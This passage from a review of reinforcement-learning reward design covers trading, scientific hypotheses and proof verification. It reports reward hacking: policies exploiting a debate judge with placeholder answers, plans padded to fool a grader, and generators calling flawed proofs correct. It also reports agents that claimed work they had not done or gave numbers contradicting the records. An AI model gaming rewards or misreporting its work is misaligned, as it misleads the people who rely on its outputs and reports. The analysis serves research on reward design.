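| Return | Consistency | Fixed reward | Dynamic reward | Plain multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| +4 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −3.6 | −7.2 | −0.8 |
| −4 | 0.9 | −2.2 | −4.4 | −3.6 |

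Plain multiplication favors sound reasoning only when the policy makes a gain. A policy that loses 4% gets a reward of −3.6 with sound reasoning and −0.8 with poor reasoning, so it can reduce the penalty for an expected loss by reasoning badly. The dynamic reward penalizes poor reasoning for both gains and losses. In the experiment, a policy trained with plain multiplication had an average consistency of 0.711 on gains and 0.578 on losses. With the dynamic reward, consistency on losses was 0.966.

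### What the trading results support

Sun and colleagues trained on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on July to October 2025. They also tested the policies on US shares without further training. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the returns.

| Training | Chinese return | Chinese consistency | US return | US consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
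| None | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Market return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |
| Market index | 17.9% | not applicable | 10.4% | not applicable |

Training only on returns badly damaged the reasoning. The dynamic reward prevented this, but it rewarded consistency, which was also the test measure, so the high score is partly to be expected. On US shares, consistency was almost the same as before training (0.777 against 0.774).

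The evidence that training improves investing is weaker. On US shares, the untrained model earned more than any trained version, although its results overlap with those of the model trained with the dynamic reward. On Chinese shares, returns and risk were both higher after training. The dynamic reward model had a lower Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, than holding the index: 3.04 against 3.31 on Chinese shares, and 1.95 against 2.42 on US shares.

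Four months contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, far fewer than the 100 independent trades in the earlier example. The standard deviations across the five runs do not capture this uncertainty, because all five traded through the same four months. Both indexes also rose, so the test includes no long downturn. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that policies can exploit quirks of a simulated market and then fail when conditions change. Trade-R1 separates training and test periods and deducts trading costs, as the survey recommends, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it across full market cycles.

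### Does a grounded rationale rule out luck?

Suppose the policy buys shares in a battery maker because the news reports a large order. The shares then rise 4% because a fire closes a rival's factory. The evidence, reasoning and decision agree, so the consistency score might be 0.9 and the dynamic reward 5.6, even though the order didn't cause the gain.

Sun and colleagues argue that a lucky gain will have a low consistency score, which shrinks its reward and the noise it adds to training. But the score depends only on the evidence, the reasoning and the decision, so a response would get the same score whether the shares later rose or fell. The formula also multiplies the skilled and lucky parts of a return by the same factor, so it cannot separate them within a trade.

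The check could still help if well-supported decisions tend to earn more, but the Chinese results show little evidence of this. Consistency was more than twice as high with the dynamic reward as with market-only training, but returns were almost identical.

The dynamic reward may encourage risk-taking. Above a consistency of 0.75, it multiplies gains by a larger factor than losses. At 0.9, a trade with equal chances of gaining or losing 4% has an average reward of (5.6 − 4.4)/2 = 0.6, although its average return is zero. If the possible gain and loss are both 8%, the average reward doubles to 1.2. The largest fall in portfolio value during the Chinese test was 9.8% before training and 12.0% after training with the dynamic reward. Training with the fixed reward led to almost the same fall as the dynamic reward, so this bias cannot be the only cause.

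A control run with returns shuffled between dates would test this more directly. If consistency and profits rose just as much in that run, the policy would have learned nothing from the real returns about choosing shares.

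## Training models to propose scientific hypotheses

Unlike forecasts, scientific hypotheses may never be tested. Suppose a model proposes that silencing a certain gene makes melanoma cells more sensitive to a cancer drug. Ordinary RLVR would need a laboratory result to score each such rollout. Researchers have instead based rewards on agreement with past experiments, criteria taken from published papers, resemblance to a published idea, likely citations and predicted results.

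### What a check can settle before the experiment

| Question | What a trainer can check in advance | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hypothesis fit existing data? | Whether melanoma cells use the gene, and how they responded to the drug before | What happens when both changes occur together |
| Is the experiment valid? | Whether the plan includes untreated cells, repeated measurements and a test that the silencing worked | Whether the result will support the hypothesis |
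| Does the analysis work? | Whether the code runs and finds a known effect in simulated data | Whether the effect exists in real cells |
| Is the idea new? | Whether a search finds an earlier paper | Whether the search missed one |
| Is it important? | Very little | Whether it leads to a treatment or further discoveries |

These checks can weed out bad proposals, but a false hypothesis can pass all of them.

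Even recognizing a published idea is difficult. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models judge research ideas, tested four evaluators on 50 ideas from published papers. Three of the evaluators could look up earlier work. One of these found the original paper for 80% of the ideas but still rated every idea as novel. The best of the four rated 42% as novel.

### Rewards from past experiments

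The results of past experiments can serve as an answer key. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses Tahoe-100M, a public dataset of about 100 million single-cell measurements that records how cells respond to drugs. Given a cell line, a drug and a gene, the policy predicts whether the drug raises the gene's activity, lowers it or has no reliable effect. The researchers counted only statistically significant changes of at least 1.5-fold and dropped ambiguous cases.

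They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own best responses, then used GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{gene}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{pathway}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}$$

*R*_gene is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. *R*_pathway is the share of pathway predictions that are correct, where a pathway is a group of genes that work together. A response that gets the gene wrong can earn at most 0.20, so it never outscores one that gets it right. But if all eight rollouts get the gene right and half of them also get the pathways right, GRPO's normalization turns the 0.15 difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The pathway term then has as much influence as the gene term would if half the rollouts had got the gene wrong.

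Wu and colleagues tested the model on five cell lines excluded from training. On average, it matched or slightly exceeded a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gene rewards added only a modest gain to the initial fine-tuning, and pathway rewards added more. Shuffling the pathway labels made the model worse than fine-tuning alone, so the gain from pathway rewards depended on correct labels.

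The same drugs and genes can appear in both training and testing, and the model's prompt may include the same drug's effect on the same gene in another cell line. The test therefore measures transfer to new cell lines and does not show that the model can predict the effects of a new drug.

Two further tests came closer to proposing hypotheses. In one, the model ranked 69 candidate interventions by how likely each was to have caused an observed change in human immune cells. It performed nearly as well as a specialized system, without training on this task. In the other, it wrote background notes for 334 past genetic screens, which are experiments that alter many genes to see which ones matter. The notes helped three larger models rank the genes the screens had identified. On a subset of 36 screens, notes written for a different screen did not produce the same gain.

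The answers in all these tests came from laboratory measurements. However, the reward does not depend on the written explanation, and past experiments provide no data for scoring a combination of gene and drug that nobody has tried.

A simulator could score such a combination. For example, the model rBio was trained with rewards from virtual-cell models, which predict how cells respond to interventions. Simulator bias is a risk because if the virtual cell overestimates the effect of silencing a certain family of genes, the policy will learn to propose those genes.

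### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, a language model extracted a research goal and criteria for a good plan, and a second model narrowed the criteria to ten. The Qwen model received only the goal, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan using the criteria and a reference solution.

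A plan meets a criterion only if the part addressing it also follows seven general guidelines, such as justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format. For the gene hypothesis, the criteria might require a control group and several drug doses, and a plan could meet them even if silencing the gene had no effect.

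The researchers had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

| Quality | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The grader contributed to this problem by rating the plans as increasingly cost-efficient during training, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, rated them as less so. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have fooled the weaker grader, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

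A rubric taken from one paper can also favour that paper's solution. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. The goal does not mention trial and error, but one criterion requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan with a different approach would lose credit even if it worked better. The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, but not the other 16%.

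Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from other fields. Three language models judged the research plans these models wrote. The judges' majority verdicts agreed only weakly with those of experts on the machine-learning plans (0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody carried out any of the plans.

### Rewarding a match with a hidden idea

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for rediscovering published ideas. The model receives the research question from a machine-learning paper and proposes a method. The reward is 1 if the proposal matches that paper's central idea and 0 otherwise.

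Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B act as the judge. Two compare the components of the two ideas and respond to each other's assessments, and the third decides. They debate whether the ideas match, not whether the proposal would work.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge because the policy repeatedly exploited the judge's weaknesses. Some responses were needlessly long, and others were vague. In one case, the policy wrote a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge had access to the original paper, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own addition matched the paper, and rewarded the response.

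Seven experts labelled 177 proposals to measure the judge's errors. When a single model made the decision, 85% of the proposals it accepted were real matches. With the debate, all the accepted proposals were real matches, but the judge accepted only 30% of the real matches, so Youden's index is 0.30. The false positive rate on new proposals is probably above zero, because the researchers used the same 177 proposals to choose between judge designs.

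Experts then rated ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students, using a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Debate reward | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

The trained model generated ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, which may have given it an advantage over the original model. But in separate tests scored by a language model, most of the gain in novelty remained without this selection.

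This reward favours ideas that resemble published work. If the hidden paper found that silencing one gene helped, a proposal to silence a different gene would receive no reward, even if it worked better. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may undervalue ideas that differ radically from existing literature.

### Citations and personal taste

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a measure of importance. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other, and trained a judge to identify the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter judge from 58.1% to 77.3%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the more-cited paper whichever paper was shown first, so random guessing would score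 about 25%.

The judge then served as a reward for proposing follow-up ideas to existing papers. It compared every pair of ideas in a group of *G* rollouts, and each idea's reward was its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of wins}}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Since every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, so a trainer cannot use it to track progress.

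Three other language models, deciding by majority vote, picked the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas over those of its original version for 81.5% of 200 test papers and 83.0% of another 200 papers published after the training period. When the judge used in training had not learned from citations, the figures were 73.0% and 70.5%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the judge had learned from citations.

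Citations also reflect fashion, so a hypothesis about a heavily studied gene may attract more of them than an equally good one about an obscure gene. Tong and colleagues tested the judge on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, and training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points. This makes prestige and broad topic less likely explanations for the gain, but it does not rule out fashion within a topic. Citations can also undervalue work that becomes influential late. No human experts rated the generated ideas, and nobody tested them experimentally.

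A reward model can also be trained to reflect what one researcher values. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each set of ratings. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered only 45.8% of pairs the same way as one of the researchers, while the one trained on the other researcher's ratings matched that same researcher on 74.6%. The two reward models also received different background information, which could explain part of the gap, but the result is still a reason for caution about experiments judged only by language models.

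Gu and colleagues tried to keep persuasive writing from raising an idea's score. A model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, and a separate judge subtracted points for faults such as unsupported claims. They then removed one component at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose preferences they were using, compare the resulting ideas with those from the full method. Removing the quality judge made the ideas worse by this measure than removing the personal reward did. Terra preferred the full method in 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without the judge, 51 against the version without the personal reward, and 45 against the version without the rewriting.

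Each doctoral researcher also compared ideas from their own trained policy with ideas from GPT-4.1. One preferred the trained policy's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce 19 or more about one time in ten, so the human evidence is weak.

### How well reward models rank ideas

Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing evaluators on recent research ideas. They reduced each paper to its title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan, so the evaluators judged each idea without a results section. The labels came from conference decisions and reviews, citations, or experts who compared ideas directly. The table includes five of these evaluators and the reward model that Xin and colleagues trained.

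| Evaluator | Accepted over rejected papers | More-cited over less-cited papers | Experts' choice between human and model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 50.4% | 47.3% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81.0% |
| InternAgent, a research agent's evaluator | 58.2% | 54.8% | 69.0% |
| Tong and colleagues' citation judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20.0% |
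| IdeaReward | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98.0% |

The best existing evaluators reached only 62.8% accuracy on conference decisions and 60.6% on citations. If the errors at 62.8% accuracy were random, about 26% (2 × 0.628 − 1) of the average training signal toward better ideas would remain. However, the general reward models' errors were not random. These models strongly favoured ideas written by language models, and a policy could exploit that preference.

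The citation judge scored 51.6% on conference decisions, well below the 79.4% to 88.5% that Tong and colleagues had reported for their main judges on pairs with different review scores. The two tests used different pairs, but the difference in input may also explain the gap. Tong and colleagues' judge read abstracts, which often report how well a method worked. The proposals in the later test included no results, and neither would a new hypothesis, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how the judge would perform on new hypotheses.

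Xin and colleagues trained IdeaReward on 19,670 pairs, some of which contrasted human ideas with those of language models. Its 98.0% in the last column may partly reflect recognizing human writing, although the researchers found that simple shortcuts did not explain its overall performance. They also had it choose the best of seven ideas for each of 60 topics. Excluding ties, two experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of cases, but the lead was not statistically significant. The researchers did not use IdeaReward to train a policy, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

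### Predicting which idea will work

A model can also learn to predict experimental results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings of machine-learning results. Given a research goal and two methods, the model predicted which scored higher. As in Tong and colleagues' test, it had to give the same answer whichever method came first.

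| Model | Language-processing tasks | Tasks in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to give only the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |

The small model's large advantage over GPT-5 nearly disappeared in other fields. Public rankings also contain few outright failures because researchers usually submit methods that worked, so a predictor trained on these rankings may not recognize the many ideas that would fail completely.

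Training for correct predictions did not guarantee useful explanations. One version stopped reasoning and still received the format reward. After the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated a few sentences before answering. The version in the last row of the table sometimes justified its choice by calling one method more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues suggest using such predictors to provide rewards, but they did not use one to train a model to propose hypotheses.

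In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how a smaller language model is trained. A proposal's true gain is how much it reduces the smaller model's prediction error compared with a standard recipe. Measuring it means training the smaller model from scratch, and the researchers estimate that doing this for every proposal in a typical run would cost more than $16 million.

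They therefore used GPT-6 Sol as a "research world model", which used records of earlier experiments to predict the gain. The policy's reward was the predicted gain, with a bonus for variety and penalties for repeated or unusable proposals. The system started with 100 real experiments. Three times during training, the researchers ran some of the policy's highest-rated proposals and added the results to the predictor's records, for a total of 200 real experiments.

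They then tested the policy by running its proposals on tasks it was not trained on. The table gives results for ordinary language models, which predict one token after another. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average real gain | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past experiments | 6.2 | 29.6% |
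| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained policy also had the highest average gain on diffusion models, which generate text differently. In a separate run that excluded one model family from training, the policy's average gain on that family was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with past experiments.

The predictor needed real experiments to stay useful. When the researchers left its records unchanged, its accuracy at ranking pairs of the policy's proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37%, worse than chance, at step 128. With regular updates, accuracy at step 128 was still 61%.

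In one example of this bias, the initial predictor predicted that a change to an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters) would help one family of models, but the change hurt them in a real run. Without updates to the predictor, the policy went from including the change in 30% of its training proposals for that family to including it in 79%. After the first update added the real result, the share fell to 8%.

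The choice of experiments also mattered. Running the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1, compared with 10.8 for a random selection of the policy's proposals. Testing highly rated proposals corrects the mistakes in the predictor that the policy is about to exploit, because those mistakes appear as high ratings.

### The missing laboratory test

None of these studies tested a trained model's new hypotheses in a laboratory. Lin and colleagues ran experiments on computers, which need only a program and processing time. Wu and colleagues compared predictions with existing laboratory measurements. The other evaluations of trained proposers relied on judgments by people or language models. Those judgments may not predict success, since Mule and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated ideas often failed to improve results in practice.

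A convincing laboratory test would compare hypotheses from the same model before and after training, without telling the experimenters which were which. If 10% of the original model's hypotheses were correct and training raised this to 15%, the test would need about 680 hypotheses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few fields can run that many separate experiments. Gene silencing is a promising exception, because a single genetic screen can test thousands of genes.

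## Case reports from large systems: proofs without an answer key

Like new hypotheses, mathematical proofs have no answer key, but a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can also differ entirely, so comparing proofs with a reference would reject many correct ones.

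A language model can read any proof written in ordinary English and look for gaps, but it may miss mistakes. If someone translates the proof into Lean, a program can check every step and will rarely miss a mistake, but it checks only what the translation expresses. Developers of large systems have used both methods, and most of the evidence comes from their own reports, not from controlled experiments.

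### Training a model to mark proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) how they trained a large model to write proofs in ordinary language. They needed a verifier first, because models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0.

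The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and end with a mark. If the experts gave a mark of *s* and the verifier gave *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. The verifier had no reference proofs, but the experts' marks served as ground-truth labels.

The verifier can earn the full reward while reporting a fault that doesn't exist. For example, it might miss a division by a quantity that could be zero, flag a correct step instead, and still correctly score the proof 0. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

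The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied part of the verifier's reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The next step was to train a proof generator with GRPO, using the verifier's marks as rewards. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to check its own work, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore required each response to contain a proof, an analysis of that proof and a mark. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

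$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own mark, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. The table shows the case where *R*_meta is 1.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

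The model gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and a much higher one for fixing it. The reward for honesty has the most effect on problems that every rollout fails. If four of eight failed rollouts admit the failure and receive 0.24, while the other four claim success and receive 0, GRPO's usual normalization turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1.

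The formula defines honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the verifier wrongly rejects a sound proof, a generator that correctly defends it loses reward.

### Labelling hard proofs with more computation

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the verifier more often missed them in a single reading. The researchers needed new labels for these proofs, so they replaced expert marking with repeated readings:

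1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts only if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. The proof receives the lowest mark that any analysis gave, provided that enough confirmed analyses gave that mark.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining unclear cases or send them to an expert.

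If the verifier detects a certain fault in 10% of readings, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Extra readings don't help with a fault the verifier can never detect, and a proof with such a fault would enter the training data labelled as correct. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

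Majority voting would work much less well. If each reading has a 30% chance of finding a fault, at least one of eight readings finds it 94% of the time, but a majority finds it only 6% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely helped models judge proofs. Their method checks the whole proof, then halves and quarters of it, and rejects the proof as soon as one reading finds a fault.

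On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, this method raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, but Youden's index still rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

Some of those extra rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and two of the objections were baseless. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A weak model therefore needs something like a meta-verifier, while a strong one can reveal mistakes in the human grades that researchers use to test it.

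### Competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and read each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 readings. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem.

The table gives these results and later ones. ZenML's *LLMOps database* is the source for the scores on the 2025 Putnam exam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a software company's blind-graded test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

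| Contest | System | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 5 of 6 problems | Gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 of 6 problems, plus partial credit | Gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 118 of 120 points | Best student: 90 |
| Putnam 2025 | A DeepSeek model | 103 of 120 points | Best student: 110 |
| Putnam 2025 | Axiom's formal prover | 120 of 120 points | Best student: 110 |
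| IMO 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 of 42 points | Gold cutoff: 29 |

The 2024 Putnam problems had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included solutions. The 2025 exam took place after the release, so it is a cleaner test. Shao and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but their own verifier graded the proofs, so this is weaker evidence than the contest results.

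DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, but other systems soon overtook it. A system called Aletheia had reached 91.9% by March 2026, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*. The DeepSeek V4 Flash run in the table cost 12 cents.

A harder test followed in June 2026, when mathematicians marked AI proofs of ten research-level results that were not in the models' training data. Nature described this combination as the first of its kind. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven right. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000.

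### What Lean certifies

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier results and axioms, which are assumed without proof, so persuasive writing has no effect on the result. Kernel bugs are rare, but Lean has had one that could have let a false proof through.

The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

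$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3$$

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous in training. If a translator accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. A policy that writes its own formal statements could earn rewards this way, which is why JURY-RL used a separate model to check each translation. Lean's Comparator tool offers some protection by checking a proof against a separately supplied statement and a list of permitted axioms, but someone still has to get that statement right.

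Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had found nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

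Translating proofs into a formal language used to be the main obstacle to formal checking, but AI has made this translation much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician can use a leading AI model to verify their own papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalization but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

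### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. The withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate of the other papers without code, because they reflect only the mistakes that people found within a day.

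Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not cover the paper's main result. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more.

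A newer release has a similar limit. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that a smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere must be the standard sphere. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and a separate build report says Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further than that proof and claim infinitely many counterexamples.

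These results show that the model can prove difficult theorems, but not which rewards OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also announces ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it does not explain how the model was trained. The rewards could have come from Lean, models grading proofs, problems with known answers, or a mixture.

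According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. But there is no comparison group, so the effect of the reward is unknown. To measure it, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the reward and try the same problems. DeepSeek published its method, but it did not report results for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so the value of that reward is also unknown.

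### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both attempts.

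Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature article, reports that the authors gave the attempts 2 and 1 points out of 6. The agents committed to a hypothesis too early and reviewed their own work too leniently, much as DeepSeek's generator did before its self-assessment training. Two papers from one point in time can show a gap, but not that it is growing. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach.

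A larger test found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes 135 follow-up papers that nine agents wrote on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents had not done or numbers that contradicted the records.

Xuan (2026), in *REE*, tested agents on 100 open-ended research problems, and the two best agents beat expert solutions on 86% and 81% of them. This seems to contradict the claimed gap, but each problem came with a working solution to improve and a numerical score for the result, so the outcome was verifiable even though the agents were free to choose their methods. The results are consistent with a gap that depends on whether someone can measure the outcome, not on how many approaches are possible.

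A measurable outcome is not always enough for agents to succeed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The improvement was easy to measure, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), even though programs can test much of that code.

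A task can also move from one kind to the other. DeepSeek-AI left written proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because their correctness was too hard to determine, but within a year a trained verifier was supplying useful rewards for them. That approach depended on faults in proofs usually being much easier to confirm than to find. A poorly chosen research question, by contrast, may have no single fault that a meta-verifier could confirm.
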